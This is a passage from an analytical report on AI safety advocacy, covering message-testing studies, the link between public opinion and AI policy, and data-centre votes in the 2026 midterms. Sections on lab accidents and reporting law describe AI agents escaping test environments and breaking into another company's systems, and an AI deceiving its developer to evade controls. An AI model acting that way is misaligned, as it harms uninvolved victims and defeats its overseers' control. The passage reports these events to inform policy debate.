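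Similar complaints now come from inside the AI safety field. Transformer cites a survey from about 2024 in which 17 prominent experts complained mainly that the community argued too theoretically and was too insular. Richard Ngo, formerly of OpenAI and DeepMind, said outsiders find it hard to trust stated motives that tend to lead to the same outcomes as deliberately seeking power. Daniel Filan, a researcher at the AI evaluation organization METR, asked people to imagine that the three biggest oil companies had all been founded by people very worried about climate change.

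Seventeen people can't speak for a whole field, but they were criticising a community they belonged to, so they had little reason to exaggerate. Transformer adds that the field leaves out many of the people AI already affects and has few women in technical roles. Akshyae Singh, who grew up in India and trains people to make videos about AI safety, asks how a group without people like him would know how he feels, which better technical knowledge wouldn't tell them.

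### The advantages of a small circle

Hibbard's happiness rule is a good argument for leaving some decisions to specialists. He was a thoughtful scientist who wanted to protect everyone, but a government that enforced his rule might have ordered every lab to build a dangerous machine. A larger public debate might have caught the mistake, but one specialist caught it within hours.

Anton Leicht told Transformer that there was "a huge epistemic gap" between people who think they are insiders and everyone else. He is wary of discussing extinction with people who lack the background to contribute, and worries that a badly run movement could squander both the experts' credibility and the public's vague support for regulation. The demands that draw crowds, such as a halt to data centres, don't necessarily make good policy. But he has no solution to the gap, and keeping the public out of the discussion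 is unlikely to narrow it.

Small groups can also act faster than governments. Illinois does not require audits of large developers until January 2028, about eighteen months after the governor signed the law. If Amodei is right about how soon a swarm of AI agents could take over much of the internet, those audits will start too late. A company can stop a training run the day it decides to, though it can also restart the run just as quickly without asking anyone.

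Finally, some knowledge is safer when only a few people have it. A thief who copies a trained model can use it without the developer's safeguards, so even the California law lets companies black out details that would endanger their security or the public's. Transformer concedes that early AI safety advocates had a reason to keep quiet, because Bostrom's book influenced OpenAI's founders.

A group can keep all three advantages while outsiders check its work. Under Hibbard's less strict scheme, private experts would still have designed the AI, and inspectors working beside them could have kept its secrets and raised an alarm quickly. Amodei's offer to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic is similar, but Hibbard's inspectors would not have needed the developer's permission.

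### Accidents inside the labs

In 2026, AI agents that frontier labs were testing reached computer systems outside the tests, and some of OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems. The people running such tests had about as much experience with these agents as anyone.

The incidents support Yudkowsky's view that accidents are a more likely danger than malice, since nobody at the labs seems to have wanted an attack. But they count against his old expectation that the most advanced projects would have the people best able to handle the problem. He could reply that today's researchers still lack the deep understanding he had in mind, and that this is why they should stop. That reply is consistent, but it means the public cannot leave safety to whichever project is ahead.

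It is harder to say whether outsiders would have done better. Government inspectors might have missed the same weaknesses, and there is no group of closely inspected labs to compare these labs with. People also learn what AI systems will do by testing them, so a regulator who punished every failed test could end up with fewer tests and models that are no safer. Hibbard would presumably blame commercial pressure, but the incidents alone don't show whether the labs were hurried or the problem is very hard.

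They do show that an insider's mistake can harm people who never agreed to the experiment. Those people depend on the lab to notice the mistake and tell someone, and the law may not require the lab to report it. In California, a loss of control counts as a critical incident if it causes death or bodily injury. If no one is killed or injured, a cyberattack by an escaped AI would generally have to cause more than $1 billion of damage to count. A smaller attack counts only if the model deceived its developer to get around its controls in a way that clearly raised the risk of catastrophe, and not during a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

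Legislators could close this gap by making companies report every case in which their AI enters a system without permission. The rule would be specific, officials could enforce it without understanding how the AI works, and victims could help by filing complaints.

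## Which messages move which audiences?

A campaigner who wants a law requiring companies to report break-ins by their AI may have ten seconds on a doorstep to interest a voter. Researchers have begun to test what to say in that time, but they have measured different things. Some asked people to rank messages. Others measured how likely people thought a catastrophe was (belief), how much it worried them (concern), or what they did about it (action).

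One person can score very differently on each measure. A father may put the chance of an AI takeover at one in five and rarely think about it, yet worry every evening about his daughter's chatbot. If a pollster asks which message he finds more compelling, he will choose the one about chatbots. He may sign only one petition, against a data centre, because a neighbour brought it to his door.

### The Seismic Foundation's ranking

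For *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Philip Trippenbach and his colleagues asked 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025 which messages about AI would make them most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They wrote three messages on each of six themes: children, extinction, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four messages drawn at random from the 18.

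Messages about jobs ranked first on average, followed by messages about children. Messages about weapons did modestly well. People more often picked messages on the other three themes as the least compelling, and extinction ranked last.

The method is called maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff. Its advantage is that people can't give every message high marks, as they often do on an ordinary rating scale. In the simplest version, a message's score is:

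score = (B − W) / N

B is the number of times people picked the message as most compelling, W the number of times they picked it as least compelling, and N the number of times they saw it. Every question adds one to some message's B and one to another's W, so the scores average zero if all the messages appear equally often. Some messages must therefore score below zero, even if all 18 would persuade readers to contact their representative.

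MaxDiff scores don't show how many people a message would move to act. Suppose the jobs message would get 40 in every 100 readers in one country to write to a politician, and the extinction message would get 30, while in a second country the figures are 4 and 3. If people judge correctly what would move them, they will prefer the jobs message in both countries, and a MaxDiff test could produce the same scores. Yet a campaigner would have two excellent messages in the first country and none worth paying for in the second.

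The Seismic Foundation's test cannot establish Trippenbach and colleagues' conclusion that extinction messages fail to move people. It had no control group of people who saw no message. It also asked people to predict their own behaviour, which they may not do well, and did not record whether anyone acted.

The order of the themes varied somewhat between groups.

| Group | How its members responded |
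|---|---|
| Aged 18–24 | Ranked extinction fourth of the six themes |
| Aged 25–34 | Responded most strongly to inequality |
| Aged 35–44 | Paid more attention to mental health |
| Aged 65 and over, with adult children | Showed the strongest engagement with children and jobs |
| People without children | Ranked children second |
| Women | Chose messages about children more than men did |
| Trump voters | Responded to weapons of mass destruction, as did the oldest people |

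In Trippenbach and colleagues' demographic breakdown, extinction came last or second to last in most groups but fourth among the youngest adults, although their abstract says it did worst in every group. Splitting 1,063 people by age probably leaves only a hundred or two in each band, too few to justify building a youth campaign on that result.

A message about AI helping someone build a weapon of mass destruction did better than one about extinction, though both are about mass death. This fits the idea that people need something familiar to compare the danger with, since they already know about nuclear and biological weapons. It is hard to explain if people mainly avoid reminders that they will die, which is one of the paper's three psychological barriers. Trippenbach and colleagues suspect that current worries about global security raised the scores.

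A theme's score also depended on how well its three messages were written. The mental health theme scored poorly largely because of one line: "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore." Without it, the theme's average was about zero. Three messages are also a very small sample of what a campaigner could say about extinction. None of them could have mentioned the attack by OpenAI's escaped agents, which came nine months later.

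A ranking also covers only the themes its researchers included. In the same month, Clearer Thinking asked Americans to rate 16 concerns about AI, and misinformation, scams and authoritarian control came top. The Seismic Foundation's themes included none of these. Only 2.4% of Clearer Thinking's participants worried more about AI's effect on themselves than about its effect on society. Campaigners who present every danger as a personal one may underestimate how much people care about the effects on society.

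Clearer Thinking found no statistically significant link between people's politics and their overall concern about AI, though conservatives worried slightly less about inequality and discrimination. This is compatible with Trump voters' greater interest in weapons, because two groups can be equally worried and still respond to different messages.

### Social Change Lab's trial

The Seismic Foundation did not test environmental harm either, and that theme did best in the largest British test. Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, published this randomised trial of 3,467 British adults in March 2026. The group had registered its plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick out a flattering result afterwards. Participants read about harms from AI, and the researchers then measured how willing they were to act.

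| Harm | Reported score on the index |
|---|---|
| Damage to the environment | 100 |
| Lost jobs | 58 |
| Damage to relationships | 38 |
| Human extinction | 14 |

The environmental message scored exactly 100, which suggests that the researchers scaled the scores for the other harms against it. If so, extinction's score of 14 means that it did much worse than the environmental message, not that 14% of readers were willing to act. The actual percentage depends on how well the environmental message did.

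By the end of the study, more than a quarter of the participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation. A signature is better evidence than a stated intention, although signing a petition at the end of an online study is about the easiest political act there is. Some of those people would have signed without reading any of the messages, so the total does not measure the messages' effect. Measuring that would require comparing the share who signed after reading about each harm with the share who signed after reading about none.

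Anger was the only emotion that predicted action. People were also more inclined to act when the harm was already happening and when it threatened others they felt responsible for. These findings are suggestive, but the link between anger and action does not show that making people angrier would make them act, because people who already campaign may be quicker to anger.

The news probably affected some of the answers. Anger about child safety surged in what participants wrote during the peak week of the scandal over people using the chatbot Grok to make fake nude images. Extinction might have scored higher in a trial held a few months later, after OpenAI's agents escaped.

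Social Change Lab and the Seismic Foundation used different methods in different countries, and both found that messages about extinction did worst. That makes this result more trustworthy than the finding about which message did best in either study. Jobs came first in America but had only a middling score in Britain, and it is unclear whether the country, the wording or the competing themes caused the difference. In its funding proposal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, Social Change Lab planned experiments in both countries. An American trial that included the environment, jobs and a real petition would help identify the cause.

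### What a longer argument can do

A message that is less persuasive than others may still persuade people, and two smaller studies suggest that longer arguments about catastrophe do. In *Effective AI Outreach*, Wilson gave each of 100 Americans one of four short texts. One reported that experts were worried. Another explained that an AI might take its goals too literally and seek power to achieve them. The third explained what superintelligence would mean through an analogy with an eight-year-old, and the last was a story in which people gradually lose control of AI.

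People spent an average of about three minutes reading and answering. Afterwards, 79% said the text had made them more concerned about catastrophic risks, and 81% said it had made them more supportive of federal regulation. The story raised concern most, by an average of 1.88 points on a scale from −1 to 3, and the text about literal goals raised it least, by 1.24. With only 25 people per text, differences this large would appear by chance about 18% of the time if all four texts worked equally well.

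The high percentages need heavy discounting. Wilson asked people to report their own change of mind. Three of the five answers were degrees of "more concerned", and only one was "less concerned". Participants could easily guess what he hoped to hear, and twenty of them were his friends and relatives. He also had no control group, such as people who read an article on another subject.

The other study took place at a public event at Harvard in March 2026. Nate Soares of MIRI spoke for about 13 minutes about the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions for another 13. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers 89 people gave before and after the event.

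The 89 people estimated twice how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, assuming that AI companies carried on largely unimpeded. They chose from bands such as 40–60% and 60–80%, and the median answer moved up one band, from 50% to 70%. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 raised their estimate and 6 lowered it.

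This audience was unlike the general public. They had chosen to attend an evening event about a book on human extinction, and 93% already agreed beforehand that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll. About half of the roughly 180 people in the room did not complete both surveys, there was no control group, and one of the two researchers was the speaker whose persuasiveness they were measuring.

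The differences within the audience are more useful than the average. Among the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and nobody lowered it. Among the ten self-described experts, nobody raised it and two lowered it. The experts had probably heard the arguments before. Their initial estimates were not noticeably higher, so they still had room to raise them. The small trial that gave readings to AI experts also found no significant effect.

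The best audience for a full explanation of the extinction risk may therefore be people who have never heard one. The deeply technical readers whom MIRI has traditionally valued are also the most likely to have already made up their minds.

None of this contradicts the two rankings. Kestin and Soares measured belief, and Wilson measured concern. Neither study compared messages about extinction with messages about jobs or children, or measured what people did afterward.

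### Do extinction stories crowd out nearer harms?

If Emily Bender is right that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms, a campaigner who warns about AI takeover could damage someone else's campaign about jobs or discrimination.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of this objection in experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Stories about existential risk made people more concerned about catastrophe but did not make them less concerned about immediate harms. Their large sample gave Hoes and Gilardi a much better chance than Wilson had of detecting a modest effect.

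The result is encouraging for campaigners who want to mention both kinds of harm, and it fits Clearer Thinking's finding that people who worry about one kind usually worry about the others. It also shows that extinction messages can change how people feel, even though they ranked last.

The experiments measure individuals' worries, but Bender's objection also applies to newspapers and legislatures. A person can become more worried about takeover without worrying any less about biased hiring software. But front-page space is limited, and a committee that uses its only afternoon on AI to discuss extinction will not get to discrimination. Testing for this displacement would require researchers to track news coverage and committee agendas rather than survey answers.

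### Making a distant danger personal

If messages about extinction do badly because it seems remote, campaigners could try to make it feel closer. *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested a way to do this for two other distant risks. Participants told an AI system about their lives, and it wrote the opening of a story in which the risk had come true for them. They continued the story for six or seven minutes while the system suggested phrases.

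The first experiment had 1,007 American participants. Some used the system to write about the risk, imagining a 14-month wait to see a specialist because of cuts to the grants that train doctors. In the second experiment, which had 894 participants, those writing about the risk imagined a cyberattack on satellites. For comparison, other participants read an expert's story about the same issue or used the same system to write about something irrelevant, such as meeting a celebrity.

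The differences in the table are in standard deviations. If answers follow a bell curve, the average person in the first group scores above about 64% of the comparison group when the difference is 0.36, and above about 75% when it is 0.67.

| | Compared with reading an expert's story | Compared with irrelevant writing |
|---|---|---|
| Science funding: how close the issue felt | 0.36 | 0.80 |
| Science funding: policy attitudes | 0.16 | 0.10 (not significant) |
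| Satellites: how close the issue felt | 0.38 | 0.90 |
| Satellites: policy attitudes | 0.54 | 0.67 |

Both issues came to feel much closer, by almost the same amount, but attitudes shifted substantially only on satellites. Ashkinaze and colleagues think this is because people had firmer opinions about science funding, which had received about 30 times as much news coverage in the previous two years. They did not test that explanation directly, but people who knew less about an issue generally moved more, as they did at Harvard.

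Opinions about AI may be getting firmer too. Diffusion's *UK Compass* found that the British public had already formed strong and largely protective views of AI, broadly consistent across demographic groups. The researchers also played people five policy messages and recorded their reactions in real time, much as Engagious did in America. If most people already favour tighter rules, a message that gets them to act would be more useful to campaigners than one that makes them favour those rules a little more.

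The participants' complaints would be useful to anyone writing about AI takeover. Some did not believe the 14-month wait, and one found the satellite story "a bit too doomsday to be believable". Precise details help people imagine a danger but also give them something to dispute. Others became so absorbed in their own predicament that they overlooked the policy. The Seismic Foundation's focus groups had shown the same problem when the topic was jobs.

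Nobody in these experiments wrote about AI takeover, and the researchers measured opinions immediately afterwards. The satellite scenario still seems a fair guide to one version of the danger. If escaped AI agents disrupted the internet, people would notice in much the same way, when their cards stopped working and they could not reach their families. A personal story about extinction is much harder to write, because the person in it has to die. Ashkinaze and colleagues also warn that the method could make an invented danger feel close.

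### Has concern about loss of control fallen?

Campaigners also argue about whether three years of public warnings have worked, and some cite incompatible figures from what appears to be the same survey. Trippenbach and colleagues write that concern about losing control of AI has held steady at around 60% in various polls, citing a British government survey from 2023 and the Seismic Foundation's survey from June 2025. Others cite the foundation for the claim that concern fell from 67% to 36% in two years.

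The Seismic Foundation's announcement of its results supports neither claim. Its 60% figure is the share of people concerned about AI replacing human relationships, and the announcement gives no figure for loss of control. The foundation ran its survey in a single month, so any trend has to come from comparing it with an earlier survey, which may have covered other countries or asked a different question. Campaigners should not use either claim as evidence of a trend until someone compares the two questions.

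Question wording can easily produce a gap as big as the one between 67% and 36%. In an August 2025 Reuters/Ipsos poll reported by Futurism, 67% of Americans said AI would have consequences beyond our control. Someone could agree with that while thinking of job losses or fake videos. But when researchers asked British adults to name the three likeliest causes of human extinction in the next hundred years, without suggesting any, only about 9% mentioned AI. Climate change came up in 58% of the answers and nuclear or other weapons of mass destruction in 42%.

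The best evidence of a trend comes from surveys that repeat the same question with the same population. Such surveys in the US found that general worry about AI was higher in 2024 than in 2023, then changed little up to the spring of 2025. Their questions covered AI's effects on people's lives and on society, a much broader subject than loss of control. They also ended before the escaped agents and public warnings of 2026. The September 2026 Politico survey, in which 63% feared that AI could end humanity, used a different question.

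Even a reliable trend would not show whether the warnings worked. Concern might have fallen without them, or risen because of the news.

### Ranking, belief, concern and action

People can believe in a danger without worrying about it. Wilson cites a 2023 survey by the research organisation Rethink Priorities in which 22% of American adults thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause extinction within 50 years, but fewer than 10% worried a lot about AI's negative effects in everyday life. Wilson argues that everyone in the first group ought to be worried, and that campaigners need only spell out the implications. This seems too hopeful, because most drivers know that cars kill people and are not anxious at the wheel, and a danger up to 50 years away is easy to put off thinking about.

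Concern does not reliably lead to action either, and the best message may depend on which action a campaigner wants. *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* (Sinclair et al., 2025) tested 17 interventions on 7,624 people. Interventions that stressed social relevance worked best for getting people to share articles and petitions, while those that got people to think about the future worked best for motivating a broad range of other actions, including donating and volunteering. An AI campaign that chose its message by counting petition signatures could therefore end up with the wrong one for recruiting volunteers.

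The success of thinking about the future is also some evidence against the view that campaigners should talk only about the present. This result may not carry over to AI, since many people have already experienced a heatwave or a flood. Still, no comparable trial has tested as many approaches to messaging about AI.

Some campaigners look for evidence outside experiments. PauseAI's largest protest, in London in February 2026, drew about 300 people, while a petition against one proposed data centre in a small Pennsylvania town collected more than 1,800 signatures. The comparison is unfair to PauseAI, because marching through London takes far longer than signing a petition. The Pennsylvania petitioners also had a specific building to oppose and a local decision they could hope to affect. An extinction message might do better with an equally clear target.

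The studies also differed in how long people spent with the messages. The Seismic Foundation's participants compared short statements, Wilson's participants read for a few minutes, and the Harvard audience listened for an hour. Messages about extinction did worst among the short statements, but changed people's minds when someone had time to explain the risk. This makes sense, since most people already know what it would mean to lose a job but have to learn why a machine might resist being switched off.

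But nobody has tested this directly. The three studies differed in length, audience and what they measured. A proper test would randomly assign people to get a slogan or a long argument, about either extinction or jobs, with a fifth group getting no message. It would offer everyone a real petition to sign, then ask a month later whether they had done anything else. The later follow-up matters because none of these studies showed that an effect lasted even a week.

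A long argument also reaches few people. It would take more than 5,500 events like the one at Harvard, at 180 people each, to reach a million. Books, films and online videos are cheaper, but people have to choose to spend time on them. On current evidence, a campaigner with ten seconds on a doorstep should probably mention jobs, children or the local data centre, depending on who answers. Someone who has an hour with people new to the subject can explain how AI might escape human control and expect some of them to take it more seriously.

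## Does a persuaded public change policy?

Even the best doorstep message affects AI only if it changes what a legislature does. Mass campaigners assume this will happen in four steps: people form an opinion, they come to rank the issue highly (salience), some of them act, and legislators respond with a law.

A public message can fail to change policy at any of several steps. Suppose a voter in Ohio reads about OpenAI's escaped agents and decides that the government should license powerful models. If she cares more about her electricity bill, she will vote on that. If she cares most about AI but tells nobody, her senator won't know. And if thousands of people like her write to him, he may still side with a donor, or support a bill that fails. ControlAI briefs legislators directly, so it doesn't need to persuade voters, make AI their priority, or get them to contact their legislators.

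*From Catastrophic to Concrete* defends the link between public persuasion and policy change partly by citing a count of nearly 300 American interest groups that scholars credit with changing policy since 1945. The count leaves out groups that tried and failed, so it can't be used to estimate a campaign's chance of success.

### Do legislators follow opinion?

The political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page published a discouraging answer in 2014. They collected 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 that asked Americans whether they favoured a particular change in federal policy, then checked whether the government made the change within four years. For each question they estimated support among people on middle incomes and among people at the 90th percentile of income. They also scored how the main interest groups lined up. With each influence on a scale from 0 to 1, their full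 model comes to:

chance of adoption = constant + 0.03A + 0.76E + 0.56G

If support among average citizens and the balance of interest groups stay the same, moving support among the affluent from one end of its scale to the other raises a policy's chance of adoption by 76 percentage points. Moving support among average citizens has almost no effect.

Critics pointed out that average and affluent Americans usually want the same things, which makes it hard to separate their influence. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien later found that the two groups agreed on about 90% of the questions. On the 185 where they disagreed, the affluent got their way 53% of the time and average Americans 47%. The model also explains only about 7% of the variation in what the government did. That makes it weak evidence that average citizens are powerless, but the same data show that policy is hard to change. Even when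 80% of the public favoured a change, the government made it only about 43% of the time.

Paul Burstein's 2003 review of thirty studies is more encouraging. Opinion affected policy about three-quarters of the times researchers tested for it, and it mattered more on issues the public cared about. But pollsters mostly ask about issues already in the news, and researchers can study only what pollsters have asked. The review therefore probably overstates how well governments respond to opinion on issues that get less coverage.

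The two findings are compatible if lobbyists do best when few voters are watching. Even when many voters are watching, public support may not be enough to change policy. In April 2013, four months after the Sandy Hook school shooting, polls showed that about nine in ten Americans supported background checks on more gun sales. The proposal failed in the Senate, where it got 54 votes and needed 60.

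### How much voters care about AI

In September 2025, Gallup found that 80% of American adults wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed AI development, as Gold reported in *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (2025). Dreksler and colleagues found similar support for regulation in earlier surveys, but also low to moderate trust in technology companies and often in governments. People who want rules but doubt that officials can write good ones may not campaign hard for them.

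It is harder to tell how highly voters rank the issue. In April 2026, only 6% of senior congressional staff expected AI or data centres to be among voters' three most important issues, while 93% named inflation and the cost of living, according to Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026). Even if the staff were wrong, their view matters because they advise legislators, who can respond only to how important they think an issue is to voters.

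By October, about four in ten registered voters told AP-NORC pollsters that new AI laws should be a high priority for Congress, while about eight in ten said the same of living costs (National Herald, *US midterm voters want Congress to tackle costs, Iran war*). In an NBC exit poll at the November midterm elections, 23% of voters called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a "major" factor (Nazzaro and Frazin, *Voters fiercely reject data centers*).

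Salience has probably risen, but much of the gap between 6% and 56% comes from how the questions were asked. The congressional staff could name only three issues, whereas voters in the exit poll could call every issue major. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports a similar result from its own exit poll, but adds that data centres were not the most important issue. Both exit polls also measured attitudes to data centres more than attitudes to superintelligence.

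### The 99–1 vote

The AI industry suffered its most lopsided defeat in Congress in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove from President Trump's budget bill a provision that would have frozen state AI laws for up to ten years. Only a month earlier, the Seismic Foundation's survey had found AI low on people's list of problems. So an issue does not have to be salient to the public before politicians will defy the industry.

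State officials influenced the result more than the general public did. Forty attorneys general and seventeen Republican governors had written to Congress against the freeze. They had state laws to protect and direct access to senators. Child-safety groups also opposed it, and Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, whose state had passed a law to protect musicians from AI imitations, abandoned a compromise she had negotiated. Polls showed that most voters disliked the idea, which made it safer to oppose, but probably few of them were following one provision of an enormous bill.

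The margin also overstates how strongly senators opposed the freeze. Ted Cruz, who had championed it, voted to remove it once he had lost. A few Republican defections had probably decided the outcome, and nearly everyone else then voted with the winning side.

The senators were also blocking a proposal, which is much easier than passing one, and the industry soon tried again. In a framework published in March 2026, the White House asked Congress to override state AI laws, and a nonprofit tied to the industry's main political fund urged Congress to adopt it, according to Common Dreams' *Watchdog's Online Tracker Shows Which Candidates Are Being Showered* (2026). The vote is reasonable evidence that attorneys general and parents' groups are worth recruiting, but much weaker evidence about whether persuading the wider public changes policy.

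### Three hundred marchers and 41 ballots

PauseAI's London march drew about 300 people. By one count, more than 800 local groups in 49 American states were organising against data centres in spring 2026.

Campaigners often cite the value of the projects these groups have stopped. The figures come from Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security company 10a Labs, and WIRED's *New report indicates a growing public resistance to data centers* (2025) describes them.

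| Period | Projects blocked | Projects delayed | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 to March 2025 | 6 | 10 | $64 billion |
| March to June 2025 | 8 | 9 | $98 billion |

The totals count a delay the same as a cancellation. For example, the second total includes a $17 billion project near Atlanta because the county imposed a 180-day moratorium. Miquel Vila, who wrote the report, also cautioned that companies were building far more data centres by then, so more communities had something to oppose.

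Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections* reports a much smaller effect. More than 300 local bans had delayed only three developments, with a combined capacity of 2.3 gigawatts, or about 6% of the 38 gigawatts that companies expected to bring into service by 2027. Both sources may be right, since a developer can give up after a hostile meeting even if no council passes a ban. But a project counted as "blocked or delayed" has not necessarily been prevented.

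On 3 November, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres and favoured new limits in 40 of them, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than a thousand people. Other trackers classify measures differently and so count a few more.

Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) reports that more than half of the measures began as citizens' initiatives. Data Center Resistance, a campaign group, estimates that technology companies and their allies outspent local campaigns by about 100 to 1. That figure comes from one side, but the industry did spend money. Build American AI, the nonprofit that wanted Congress to override state laws, spent over $5 million advertising the benefits of data centres in Ohio, Wisconsin and Kansas (Truthdig, *Data Center Group Spent Millions to Influence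 Ohio Election*, 2026), but the limits passed in all three states.

Residents of these towns could turn their opinions into law unusually directly. Someone who disliked a project could collect signatures from neighbours and then vote on the rule. Nobody can put PauseAI's proposed treaty on a ballot, so a marcher in London has to influence a government that must then persuade other governments.

### Limits on buildings and limits on AI

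The local measures cover power demand, size, farmland, public consultation and the pace of approvals. They don't require anyone to test a model or report an escaped agent.

Restrictions on data centers could still slow advanced AI by making computing power scarcer, but companies have ways around them. The most common type caps a facility's electrical demand, typically at 25 megawatts, and Tom's Hardware says OpenAI and Anthropic are already looking for sites of 20 to 30 megawatts. One Kansas measure bans facilities that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, so a developer might comply by changing the cooling system. Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* reports that analysts also expect some projects to move to other states.

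People who oppose data centres may not also support rules on advanced AI. Survey researchers report in The Conversation's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) that 65% of the 1,000 Americans they surveyed in August 2026 opposed having a data centre in their community. The researchers then asked people to explain the opposition in their own words. Environmental damage came up in 28% of the answers, quality of life in 15% and utility bills in 10%. Only 13% mentioned distrust of AI or its industry.

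The CBS exit poll is more encouraging for AI campaigners. Voters who thought AI would do more harm than good generally opposed a local data centre, while those who expected it to help society were more open to one. Many data centre opponents therefore probably have some sympathy for stricter AI rules, even if concern about water brought them to the meeting, but they may stop campaigning once the developer withdraws.

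Texas is the best example of public anger changing state policy. Governor Greg Abbott had said Texas would be the "epicenter of AI development". As the backlash grew in 2026, he announced that the state would stop issuing new permits for data centres. Some permits kept going through until the advocacy group Public Citizen noticed and the state shut down its automatic system. Abbott changed course before the election, presumably because he feared losing votes, but he lost anyway. Even so, the public got only a pause in construction from him.

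### What the midterms showed

Two rival networks of political committees, Leading the Future and Public First, spent heavily on candidates for Congress. Leading the Future got most of its money from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, the firm's two founders, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife. Anthropic and Dario Amodei helped fund Public First. The table's results come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026), published when two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided.

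| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Position on AI | Light federal rules that replace state laws | Stricter rules, with states free to pass their own |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates who won | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |

Leading the Future's record looks better, but it gave much of its money to candidates in safe seats. Many of the advertisements had nothing to do with AI. The Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026) quotes one that praises an Oregon Democrat for standing up to drug companies. A vote won by that advertisement expresses no opinion on AI regulation, so neither network's success rate measures what the public wants.

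The race most clearly about AI was a Democratic primary in Manhattan, where Alex Bores, who had written New York's AI safety law, lost by about four points. Leading the Future spent roughly $8.2 million against him, but Public First spent about $13.2 million for him (HR NEWS, 2026, *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms*). The winner had the governor's endorsement and $10 million in support from a committee backed by Michael Bloomberg. Bores's loss does not show that the industry can defeat any candidate it opposes, or that supporting regulation wins elections.

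Both networks largely withdrew after the primaries. According to HR NEWS's summary of an analysis by The Intercept, only 5% of their direct spending went to contested general-election races. The Intercept attributes this to the public's hostility to AI and data centres. Leading the Future says money does more good in primaries, where voters know less about the candidates. Both factors probably played a part. Brockman also dropped a planned $25 million donation after OpenAI employees objected to the campaign against Bores, so lab staff had some influence on the election too.

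The industry's most embarrassing loss was in South Carolina, which Trump had carried by 18 points in 2024. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* (2026) that committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican senator Darline Graham, who lost. Democrats had made an issue of data centres in several of the states they won.

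It is hard to tell how many votes opposition to data centres changed. In the August survey, 48% of people who opposed data centres planned to vote for the Democratic House candidate and 25% for the Republican. Opponents still leaned Democratic after the researchers accounted for party, ideology and demographics. But someone who was angry with Republicans about prices or the war with Iran may have come to dislike data centres because Trump promoted them. CBS found that most Republicans shared campaigners' opposition to a local data centre, yet they still predominantly voted Republican.

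The election seems to have had more effect on what politicians say. Leading the Future's network spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the governor-elect of Florida, who then supported state AI regulations that the network's funders opposed. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the network's top beneficiaries, called for federal guardrails. These are only statements, but they show that donors cannot simply buy the positions of candidates they help.

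Public First helped elect two state legislators, Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, who had written AI laws for their states. They will know how to draft a federal bill, but a determined minority in the Senate can still block it.

### Is AI becoming a party issue?

In November 2025 the Pew Research Center reported that nearly identical shares of Republicans and Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. In the August 2026 survey, majorities in both parties opposed data centres, but the share was higher among Democrats (76%) than among independents (67%) or Republicans (52%). The two surveys asked about different things, so they do not prove that opinion has polarised.

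Politicians are further apart. Financial Express' *Why Pro-AI groups poured $29 Million into US midterms* (2026) reports that Newsweek scored members of Congress on their support for data centres, with Republicans averaging 3.64 and Democrats 1.97. Groups sceptical of AI spent $9 million attacking Republican candidates and less than $1 million attacking Democrats. A Republican senator who sees these figures may well decide that AI safety is a Democratic cause.

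Some evidence suggests that positions on AI regulation do not always follow party lines. Public First has a Republican co-founder and supported the Utah Republican Celeste Maloy, who has proposed a bill on testing AI systems for nuclear risks. Early in the campaign, the top three beneficiaries of Leading the Future were Democrats. Towns in Kansas, a Republican state, voted for some of the strictest limits on data centres.

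On balance, the parties in Congress have begun to divide over data centres, but their voters have not yet divided much over AI safety. Campaigners have reason to keep voters from dividing further. An AI bill will need votes from at least four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster, which the background-check proposal failed to do by six votes. Attacks on Republicans over data centres may have won Democrats some seats, but they could also lose an AI bill the Republican votes it needs.

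### Comparing the three audiences

Effective altruists often choose between causes by asking how big a problem is (scale), how little attention it gets (neglect) and how much extra effort would help (tractability). A 2026 comparison uses judgement rather than measurement to rate audiences for AI safety messaging on the same three criteria.

| Audience | Scale | Neglect | Tractability |
|---|---|---|---|
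| The public | High, but mostly through policymakers | High | Uncertain: people are easy to inform, but this may not change policy |
| Policymakers | High and direct | Medium | Medium to high for those who can get a meeting |
| Lab staff | Very high per person | Low | Low, because they know the arguments and face commercial pressure |

If public opinion proved to have little effect on law, the public's tractability rating would fall from uncertain to low. Its scale rating would also have to fall, because most of the public's influence runs through policymakers. The public would still be neglected, but the neglect would be justified. Policymakers would then look like the better audience, though not an easy one, because legislators with nothing to fear from voters are freer to please the companies, which already get more meetings with them.

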